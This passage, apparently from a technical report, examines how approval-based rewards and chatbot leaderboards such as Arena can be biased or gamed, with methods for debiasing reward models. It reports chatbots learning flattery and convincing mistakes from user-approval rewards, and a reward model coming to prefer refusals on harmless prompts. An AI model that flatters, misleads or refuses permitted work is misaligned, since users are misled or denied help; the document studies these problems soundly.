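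Human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and that result still matters because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. They also changed only one of the three settings. In programming, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the prompts, they doubt that the cuts explain most of the effect. Together, the two papers suggest that approval is most dangerous as a reward when neither the chatbot nor the person or program scoring it can find out whether an answer is right. On a chat platform, that could happen when a user asks about a document that the model can't open and the user hasn't read.

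Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that systems in public use have misled users after training on user feedback. They distinguish this feedback from that of paid annotators, who can follow instructions and have less reason to favour flattering answers.

### What longer conversations reward

A developer can also measure approval without asking users, for example by tracking how long they keep talking. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta, using 3.1 million of its messages to the public. They trained classifiers to predict reactions such as whether a user would reply, reply at length, or reply cheerfully. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the system used the one a classifier scored as most likely to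 get the desired reaction.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 checked them for controversial or unfriendly content. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

| What the classifier predicted | Lead over usual replies (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual BlenderBot reply | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
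| The user will reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user will write at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user will write at least 5 joyful words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies to keep people talking made the replies more controversial but no more preferred. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into answering again. The percentages are in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 replies per method. With a sample that small, the rise in controversy could be due to chance.

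The joyful signal beat BlenderBot's usual replies on every measure in the table, but Pang and colleagues did not test whether it made the chatbot more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot's approval might draw cheerful replies from users while making their judgement worse. Approval also makes users more willing to return, so a developer who replaces thumbs-up ratings with a count of repeat visits may still be rewarding flattery.

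Pang and colleagues point out that deploying a model again can correct some mistakes. If the new chatbot asks too many questions, users may become impatient, and their impatience will show up in the next round of data. Flattery that annoys people could be corrected the same way, but an error that users enjoy or never notice won't produce complaints.

### Does a follow-up question mean approval?

*WildReward* uses the content of the user's next message, instead of its length, to train a reward model on WildChat. Only about 1% of follow-up messages were explicitly positive, compared with 17% that were negative. The paper therefore adds a category called "positive engagement" for messages that build on the answer with interest or approval, such as "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" These messages score 3 out of 4, below explicit thanks but above corrections and rejections.

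They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive. If a user gave positive feedback within two turns and the messages were similar in meaning, they assumed that the user had been satisfied in between. This added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. These figures imply that positive examples make up nearly three in ten of the final 186,000, although explicit approval had accounted for only about one in 18 of the messages that contained feedback. Most of the positive labels therefore probably depend on the broader definition of approval.

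This is worth trying because satisfied people rarely thank a chatbot, and a reward model trained almost only on complaints learns little about good answers. Someone who asks how to apply an idea to drones, for example, has probably understood and accepted the explanation so far. The researchers read 20 of the relabelled cases and found that 90% supported their assumption, although with so small a sample the true share could be about 70% to 97%.

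The larger of the two resulting reward models scored 69.7% on a benchmark section designed to expose preferences for length and style, compared with 62.8% for the best established reward model the researchers tested. The smaller one lost about two percentage points on both chat and maths when they removed the relabelled neutral messages. They did not report a model trained without the "positive engagement" category, so that category's contribution is unknown.

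But a follow-up can also mean that the answer left something out. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then writes "Great, and how long do I boil it?" sounds engaged, but a better recipe would have included the time. A user who gets the complete recipe may close the window and start cooking, which leaves no message to label. Rewarding engagement could therefore teach a chatbot to leave out useful details. It could also reward flattery, since flattering answers may draw more enthusiastic replies.

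The labelling instructions have another weakness. They tell the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, not to assume that users are satisfied because they continue the topic. But when a user's message is unclear, they let the model judge the previous answer itself and label the message as positive engagement if the answer was good or as a rejection if it was poor. Some labels may therefore record gpt-oss-120b's opinion instead of the user's, and the researchers do not say how many. The reward model's success could come partly from learning that opinion.

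When the researchers used the larger reward model to train a Llama chatbot, the chatbot's scores rose by 8.2 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks where an AI judge compares answers. On three tests with right and wrong answers, its scores rose by 4.3, 2.0 and 0.9 points. Accuracy improved along with approval, unlike in the resignation example, where quality stalled. None of the benchmarks tests whether the chatbot became more flattering or began to leave out details.

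Correcting about 572 labels for justified refusals raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that a chatbot should refuse, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts. The model now preferred a refusal to a helpful answer on more than a quarter of the harmless prompts.

Follow-up questions are worth using as a weak positive signal if a developer first checks them against users' own verdicts. The platform could ask a random sample of people who wrote follow-ups whether the previous answer gave them what they needed. The developer could also separate questions that explore something new from those that ask for something the user had already requested, and count only the first group as positive.

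### Warning signs

Rising approval with flat accuracy deserves investigation, but it can have an innocent explanation. A chatbot may explain its correct answers more clearly, so that more people recognise them as correct. To find out, a developer needs questions with known answers and separate approval rates for right and wrong ones. In this invented example, 60% of answers are correct both before and after training:

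| | Approval of correct answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| After training: clearer explanations | 95% | 32.5% | 70% |
| After training: more convincing mistakes | 80% | 55% | 70% |

Overall approval rises by ten points in both cases, but people accept many more mistakes only in the last row. A developer with only a few hundred such questions could detect a difference of that size.

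Disagreement between users and experts is another sign. OpenAI's expert testers couldn't say precisely what was wrong with the GPT-4o update, and the company gave more weight to the users who liked it. A developer can ask testers who have doubts to collect examples, then count how often the old and new versions show the behavior in those examples. To measure sycophancy, the developer can use the reversed-dispute test from the comparison of API and website answers.

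Gains that appear only in the training signal or in closely related measures are also suspicious. If thumbs-up clicks are part of the reward, a higher share of thumbs-up in an A/B test is weak evidence that the answers improved. Developers should keep at least one measure out of training and look for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a model that starts choosing the same letter for every multiple-choice question.

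Users need time to act on advice before a platform can measure their later satisfaction with it. The platform has to ask them directly, since a return visit may only mean that they enjoyed the chatbot's approval. A woman who resigned without notice might give the chatbot a thumbs-up that evening and regret its advice when a new employer asks for a reference. If users' immediate approval keeps rising from one version to the next while their later answers stay flat or get worse, the developer should stop increasing the weight on immediate approval and find out what users were rewarding.

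## Checking whether a leaderboard has been gamed

A leaderboard can mislead even when every vote is sincere. Developers choose which models to enter, may keep disappointing scores private, and can build a version of a model specifically for the voters. Even without these tactics, a few votes can decide first place when the top two models are nearly tied.

### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose a developer enters the same model on a platform 27 times under different code names. The model's true rating is 1,400, and each measured score has a standard error, or typical random error, of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes without ties would give. The developer then publishes only the highest score.

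Random errors lower scores as often as they raise them, but the highest of 27 scores is almost always one that luck has raised. Its expected value is

$$E[\text{highest score}] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n$$

where μ is the true rating, σ is the standard error, and *m*<sub>n</sub> is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws, *m* is about 2.0, so the published score will be about 1,420, or 20 points too high.

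| Entries tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess (points) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 |

An excess of 20 points makes the model appear likely to win about 53% of votes against an equally good model, which can raise it several places where scores are close together. Readers can't detect this excess from the confidence interval. The 95% interval from a single test lies entirely above the true rating 2.5% of the time, but the interval for the highest of 27 scores does so about half the time.

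New votes on the published model gradually correct the error. If the platform pools them with the 1,200 test votes, the expected excess falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800. Discarding the test votes would remove the excess immediately.

Real variants usually differ, so the developer may also find one that voters like better. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The highest score will be about 28 points above the average variant's true rating, with 14 points coming from luck and 14 from a real advantage with voters. Fresh votes remove only the luck. The real advantage may come from greater accuracy or from using more emoji.

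### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena published in April 2025, found that several large developers could choose among scores in this way. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the result. They disclose Cohere's entries and say they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary rivals.

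The researchers combined public votes, past leaderboards and Cohere's own records, covering about 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the three months. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

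These counts show how many scores Meta could choose from, but the researchers couldn't see the scores themselves, so they tried the tactic with Cohere's models. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

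LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so picking the better of two would add about 6 points on average. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 38-point difference between the two larger models. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but two equal models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time.

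The two sides disagree most about how much a developer can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena replies that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, so its results can't be used to estimate the gain on Arena. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes.

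LMArena's 11-point figure counts only gains from luck. The company considers any larger gain a real improvement and approves of Arena helping developers find their best models. This view is reasonable as long as voters reward the quality the leaderboard is meant to measure. If they also reward padding, private testing helps developers find out how much padding wins the most votes.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

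Each private variant also brings its developer more data. When the researchers increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer that serves its own model through an API sees every prompt Arena sends to it, but one whose model runs on another company's servers has to use public data releases or ask Arena for a sample. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* provided for sharing up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model with its developer.

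*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) received a combined 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of comparisons. The highest daily figure for a Reka model was 3.3%.

LMArena said the study undercounted open models and put their share at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about categories, because the study separately counts 41 models, with 8.9% of the data, as fully open-source. Adding these to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Reweighting the votes can keep this from biasing the ratings, but developers whose models are shown more often still receive more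 data.

Arena data are useful partly because users repeat themselves: in Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. An AI judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

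| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Arena's ranking, but that correlation comes from models trained in many different ways and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

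The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model learned to do well on Arena without improving in general. But MMLU tests knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, so it could miss improvement in tasks such as writing cover letters. Testing the model on chat prompts from another source would show more clearly whether the gain carries over. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help a model answer Arena-like prompts. It is weaker evidence that this makes the leaderboard misleading, because a developer whose users ask similar questions might benefit from the data as much as one that only wants a higher rank.

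### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy that favoured large companies. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, and said this was two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had left this unclear.

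*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. It still allows several variants and shares their results privately with the developer. A cap alone would have limited value, since the highest score among three equally good entries, each with a standard error of 10 points, would still be about 8 points too high.

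Arena instead labels the scores that selection may have affected. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously before release has been marked "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes. LMArena first proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes, to apply only when more than 10 models were being tested at once. The label now covers every model tested this way, but the policy no longer gives a number. If Arena pooled 2,000 new votes with the 1,200 test votes in the earlier example, the expected excess would fall from 20 points to 7.5.

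The study also criticised how Arena retires models. It found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This happened to about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, so a model that is good at Russian gains nothing if Russian prompts become common after it leaves. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The researchers chose the simulation's win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is on Arena. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

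### A version built for voters

A developer can also enter a model that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download but entered a different version on LMArena. Its launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

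Within days, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoji. The experimental version also lost ground when Arena applied style control.

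Meta had some defence, since Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. Meta told The Verge that it was trying out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Readers could therefore see that the score belonged to an experimental model, but they could not tell how the downloadable version would compare. Neowin reported that the downloadable version ranked below months-old rivals when Arena tested it.

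The votes may have been an accurate record of what users liked, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about a different model. Collecting new votes corrects for selecting a model whose score was high by chance, but more votes on the experimental version couldn't have corrected this mistake. It isn't clear from these statements whether Meta chose the experimental version because it had scored best among its private variants.

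Tuning a model to please users is not dishonest in itself. If Meta had released the experimental version, its score would have measured how much voters liked the released product, though not how accurate it was.

Arena's current rules address the mismatch. If a developer wants a score at launch for a model available only on Arena, it has to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference. The April 2026 version of the policy let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the newer version omits that permission. Outsiders can check an open-weight model by running it on published prompts and comparing its answers with the ones Arena's users saw. They can't check a proprietary model as thoroughly, because the developer can change it at any time.

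### When two votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how many votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model. Because trying every combination would take far too long, the paper's method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes together, and recalculates the ranking. It may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, but the recalculation confirms every change it reports.

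On an older Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, and removing them lifted it above GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper gives the opposite order in places, but removing a model's losses can only help it.) The table shows the results for other leaderboards, including two from sport:

| Ranking | Results in the data | Removed to change the leader | Share |
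|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| Tennis (ATP) | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

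Most of the 57,477 votes involved neither of the two leaders, so the 0.003% share is less alarming than it sounds. Removing two votes can change the leader only when the top two models are practically tied, as these must have been. Suppose a model has 2,000 votes against opponents of mixed strength. Removing one loss to a model that it should beat 90% of the time raises its rating by about 0.4 points. Removing two such losses raises it by about 0.8 points, less than a tenth of the rating's standard error of nearly 9 points.

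Larger gaps are less fragile. In the same example, closing a 40-point gap would require removing about 100 such losses. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they left out the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of 2, and when they left out the second to fifth models, it took 63. Those 63 votes were still only about 0.1% of the dataset, but they were chosen for their effect. When 1% of the votes (about 575) were removed at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard in the table, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

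Accounting for uncertainty makes the ranking more stable, but not completely so. When Huang and colleagues treated models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, they had to remove 29 votes instead of 2 to change the group in first place on Arena. The intervals account only for random noise, not for the removal of the most influential votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it combines carefully written questions with expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so the top two models may simply be further apart. It is also hard to blame careless voters for all of the fragility, because 17 out of more than 100,000 basketball games decide which team ranks first, even though nobody disputes who won each game.

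The two Arena votes look odd. One user wanted to learn how to make installable Python packages, and another wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Both preferred an answer from a much lower-ranked model. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, predicted that a typical user would choose GPT-4's answer in both cases. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that such voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. They may also have had a good reason, such as wanting a shorter explanation. An auditor who deleted these two votes because they changed the result would also be gaming the ranking. A fair rule for removing careless votes has to apply to every model.

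### Careless and dishonest votes

Careless votes shrink the gaps between models and can reorder models that are close together. They may also be more common on some kinds of prompt than others. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

Dishonest votes do more damage because they all push in the same direction. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of added votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that changing the leaderboard would take roughly a thousand votes if the platform had no defences. Both results come from simulations, so they show that the ranking was vulnerable but not whether anyone had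 rigged it.

Hiding the models' names gives some protection, but only while voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. The second study was a collaboration with Arena's developers, who began adding logins and a test to block automated voting. Limiting how often one person can vote and checking for suspicious patterns also make manipulation harder. Paid human voters would be harder to stop than a program, because each person could pass the login and vote at a normal pace.

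In September 2025, Arena started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently, including one for comparisons in which an answer reveals the model's identity. Arena reports that this barely changed the rankings, although models with few votes could move more. The small change suggests that the votes the filters caught had little effect on the rankings, but it isn't evidence of how many dishonest votes the filters missed.

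Filters can also remove honest people's votes. Someone who always prefers plain paragraphs may look unusual on a platform where most users like lists. Arena could publish how many votes each filter removes and how the ranking changes, without revealing details that would help someone avoid detection.

### Reading a leaderboard

The top of this invented leaderboard contains several of these problems. Suppose a company wants to choose one of the four models for its customer service:

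| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Votes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aster Experimental | 1,482 | ±16 | 1,900 | Preliminary |
| 2 | Birch | 1,476 | ±4 | 24,000 | – |
| 3 | Cedar | 1,473 | ±5 | 21,000 | – |
| 4 | Dogwood | 1,441 | ±6 | 15,000 | – |

The company should first check whether it can buy Aster Experimental. If the version on sale is different, the leaderboard score doesn't apply to it. The score also doesn't apply if the leaderboard tested the model with a larger reasoning budget or a different system prompt than the company plans to use.

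The company should then compare the intervals. Arena publishes a rank spread for each model, from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Aster, Birch and Cedar could each rank anywhere from first to third, so the company should treat them as tied. Even if Aster's six-point lead over Birch were real, Aster would win only about 51% of votes between them.

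Aster's "preliminary" label is a reason to ask its developer how many variants it tested. If it tested ten equal variants with 1,900 votes each, luck would have added about 12 points to the highest score, twice Aster's lead. The company could wait for more votes to see whether the score falls. A steady score wouldn't prove quality, though, because a model built to please voters would also keep its score.

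Dogwood is clearly behind Birch in the votes, and a few odd votes couldn't close the gap. But Birch's 35-point lead means only that it would win about 55% of votes between the two, and much of that lead could come from formatting. The company can compare the rankings with and without style control, and read some of the models' answers if the platform releases them. If Dogwood is much cheaper, the company has good reason to test both models on a few hundred of its own customers' questions before paying more for Birch.

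## Correcting the data and deciding what it can be used for

An auditor who finds a fault in a set of votes can delete the affected votes, change them, count them differently or collect better ones. Each correction relies on an assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, the correction removes useful information along with the fault.

| Correction | What it assumes | What it can fix | What it may destroy |
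|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering: delete suspect comparisons | A rule can find bad votes without favouring any model | Duplicates, display faults, careless votes | Sincere votes from people with unusual tastes |
| Relabelling: change the winner | Someone knows the right winner | Votes that conflict with a stated policy or a checked fact | Real preferences, such as a dislike of curt refusals |
| Reweighting: count some votes more than others | Votes within each group suit the new purpose | The wrong mix of prompts or users | Precision, if a few votes carry most of the weight |
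| Regression adjustment: estimate ratings with style held equal | The style features are not part of quality | Rankings that reward length or formatting | Credit for useful detail |
| Contrast pairs: add answers that differ only in style | Both answers have the same content | A reward model's reliance on style | A real taste for that style |
| Debiased reward model: change how the model learns | The developer can name the bias or test for it | Biases that are hard to remove from the data by hand | Accuracy where style and quality go together |
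| New collection | The developer can reach the right people | Gaps that no reanalysis can fill | Comparability with the old votes |

Suppose the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 comparisons. A developer could delete 200 of those 600 at random, leaving 400 wins on each side, so that length no longer predicts the winner. But if 300 of the longer answers won because they included something the user needed, this would also delete about 100 of those votes. Reweighting produces the same balance by counting each of the 600 as two thirds of a vote, but the 300 useful votes then count as only 200. Both methods also assume that longer answers should win half the time, which nobody has checked.

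Relabelling needs a source of better labels. An AI judge is cheap, but *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026) reports that such judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A developer who uses one to correct a bias towards length may therefore introduce a bias towards the judge's own writing.

### Teaching a model that style makes no difference

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trace a model's reliance on a feature to either of two patterns in its training data: winning answers have more of the feature on average, or the feature tends to accompany quality. More votes from the same platform would also contain both patterns.

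They add ties, which are pairs of answers with the same content and different styles. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) for a tie is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\right]$$

where *m* is the difference between the rewards the model gives the two answers. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when *m* is zero, and rises to 1.13 when *m* is 2. Training therefore pulls the two rewards together. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, so Moya and colleagues suggest adding the ties with the largest differences when training time is limited. Their proof that this is the best choice assumes a simplified model, but in their experiments with language models, selected ties reduced the reliance on style about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

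Ties teach a model to ignore a feature. They are a milder correction than the examples Bharadwaj and colleagues used, which teach it to penalise the feature because the answer containing it always lost. A developer whose users really prefer numbered steps should not use either correction on that feature.

### Hiding length from the reward model

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, change the training objective instead of the data. Before a reward model scores an answer, it converts the text into a list of numbers. Their method, called DIR, adds a small second network that looks at the difference between two answers' lists, *h*, and guesses whether the winner was the longer one. Training then has two aims, to predict the votes and to make that guess harder:

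$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln\sigma(r_i^{w}-r_i^{l}) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\ln q(b_i\mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\ln q(b_j\mid h_i)\right]$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for a batch of *B* comparisons, where *r*<sup>w</sup> and *r*<sup>l</sup> are the scores of the winner and the loser. In the second part, *b* records whether the winner was longer, *q* is the probability that the second network gives to that label, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The bracket compares the second network's prediction for the pair's own label with its average prediction for all the labels in the batch. If *h* contains no information about length, the two are equal on average and the penalty disappears. (The paper prints this part with a minus sign, which would reward the bias, but it is clear from the text that training should reduce it.) Training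 alternates between the two networks, so the second keeps getting better at predicting the label while the reward model leaves less information about length in *h*.

Li and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in several styles. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, though some of the remaining correlation may reflect useful detail in longer answers.

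The effect on formatting was much larger. They repeated the experiment in which a small number of planted pairs teaches a reward model to prefer bold text and lists, and compared DIR with filtering out the formatted examples:

| Reward model | Bold preferred | Lists preferred | Accuracy on four parts of RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3%, 71.4%, 83.1%, 85.1% |
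| Formatted examples removed | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2%, 64.4%, 75.5%, 81.4% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0%, 80.1%, 89.6%, 92.2% |

Filtering and DIR both removed the preference for formatting. Filtering lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench, while DIR raised it on three and lowered it by 5.3 points on the fourth. The loss from filtering is odd because the planted pairs it was meant to remove contained no information about quality. The filter may also have removed ordinary comparisons that happened to contain formatting, or the difference may partly reflect variation between training runs.

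Li and colleagues then used the length-corrected reward model to train a Llama chatbot. Its average over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, but about three quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, and its score on a reading test fell from 66.5 to 62.0.

DIR needs a label for every bias it removes. For length, a program can easily check which answer is longer. For flattery, the researchers knew which answers to label because they had inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." themselves. A developer with real votes would first have to identify which answers contain flattery.

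### Reweighting every comparison

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses the RM-Bench benchmark to define style bias. RM-Bench has three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Hard ones the wrong answer does, and in the Normal ones the styles match. A reward model that relies on style therefore does well on the Easy comparisons and badly on the Hard ones.

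They trained an ordinary reward model on 74,508 comparisons and estimated how giving each one more weight would change the model's loss on the three groups. To do this, they made many small changes to the trained model's parameters and recorded which losses rose and fell together. They then calculated a weight, ρ, for each comparison and trained a new model with those weights:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d)_j, \qquad L = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,\ell_j}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

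Here χ is the table of estimated effects, and *d* is the change the researchers want. They set *d* to (2, −1, −2) to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. The pseudo-inverse χ<sup>+</sup> gives the smallest weight changes that should produce this result, α sets their strength, and ℓ is the ordinary loss for each comparison. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those comparisons.

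They also tried a finer target, which specified the change separately for five kinds of prompt:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

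The researchers wanted some of the fall in accuracy on Easy, because a model with no preference for style should do equally well on all three groups. But accuracy on the Normal comparisons, where style can't help, barely changed. The new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

The three-part target also lowered accuracy in the Easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% on requests that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to 2,112 training comparisons in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. These comparisons rewarded length, but they also taught the model to penalize needless refusals. When the researchers reset those weights to 1, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained.

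The results depend heavily on RM-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used both to calculate the weights and to measure success. They also looked at RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings, so it isn't a fully independent test. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The weights worked on smaller and larger models of the same family, but on a Llama model the gain on Hard was only 2.8 points.

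Methods that need fewer resources involve similar trade-offs. *SteerRM* (2026) turns off the features in a trained reward model that respond to Markdown. In the best result from its main tests, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, scores rose 10.3 points on Hard and fell 5.5 on Easy. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to separate spurious factors from useful ones without a list of the spurious ones. A developer would still have to check what the method removed.

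### Collecting better comparisons

Analysts can't answer some questions from old votes, even by reweighting them. A platform that wants to know how formatting affects votes should assign it at random. Each model writes its answer once, and the software randomly shows each answer with formatting or as plain text, independently of the other. Exactly one answer will be formatted in about half of the comparisons. A total of 2,400 comparisons would therefore yield about 1,200 of these, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 54% preference for formatting. Length is harder to randomise because changing it means rewriting the answer.

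The platform could also ask a random tenth of voters to choose the main reason for their vote from a short list, before it reveals the models' names. The options might include "more accurate", "easier to read" and "the other one refused". The answers would help separate votes against refusals from votes against bad writing.

User identifiers show whether a few very active people are behind a pattern, but they also make people easier to identify. Termignon and colleagues chose privacy for compar:IA, which keeps only short-term session identifiers. Before release, the platform uses a language model to find conversations that contain personal data and leaves them out entirely, because masking individual names could miss some. This removes about 5% of conversations. People probably reveal more about themselves when they ask about illness or debt, so the filter may change the mix of topics. A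 platform should therefore report how many conversations it removes from each topic. To keep some of the benefit of identifiers, it could give each user a random code, store the key separately from the conversations, and issue new codes with every release.

Voters should also be able to check the factual claims they read. If a random half of them can open a source for each claim, any difference between the two halves' votes shows how much votes cast without sources depend on claims people couldn't check.

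Finally, the platform can ask some users again a week later. It could show the same two answers in reverse order, hide the original vote, and ask which turned out to be more useful. Many people won't reply, so the analyst should compare the first votes of those who do and those who don't.

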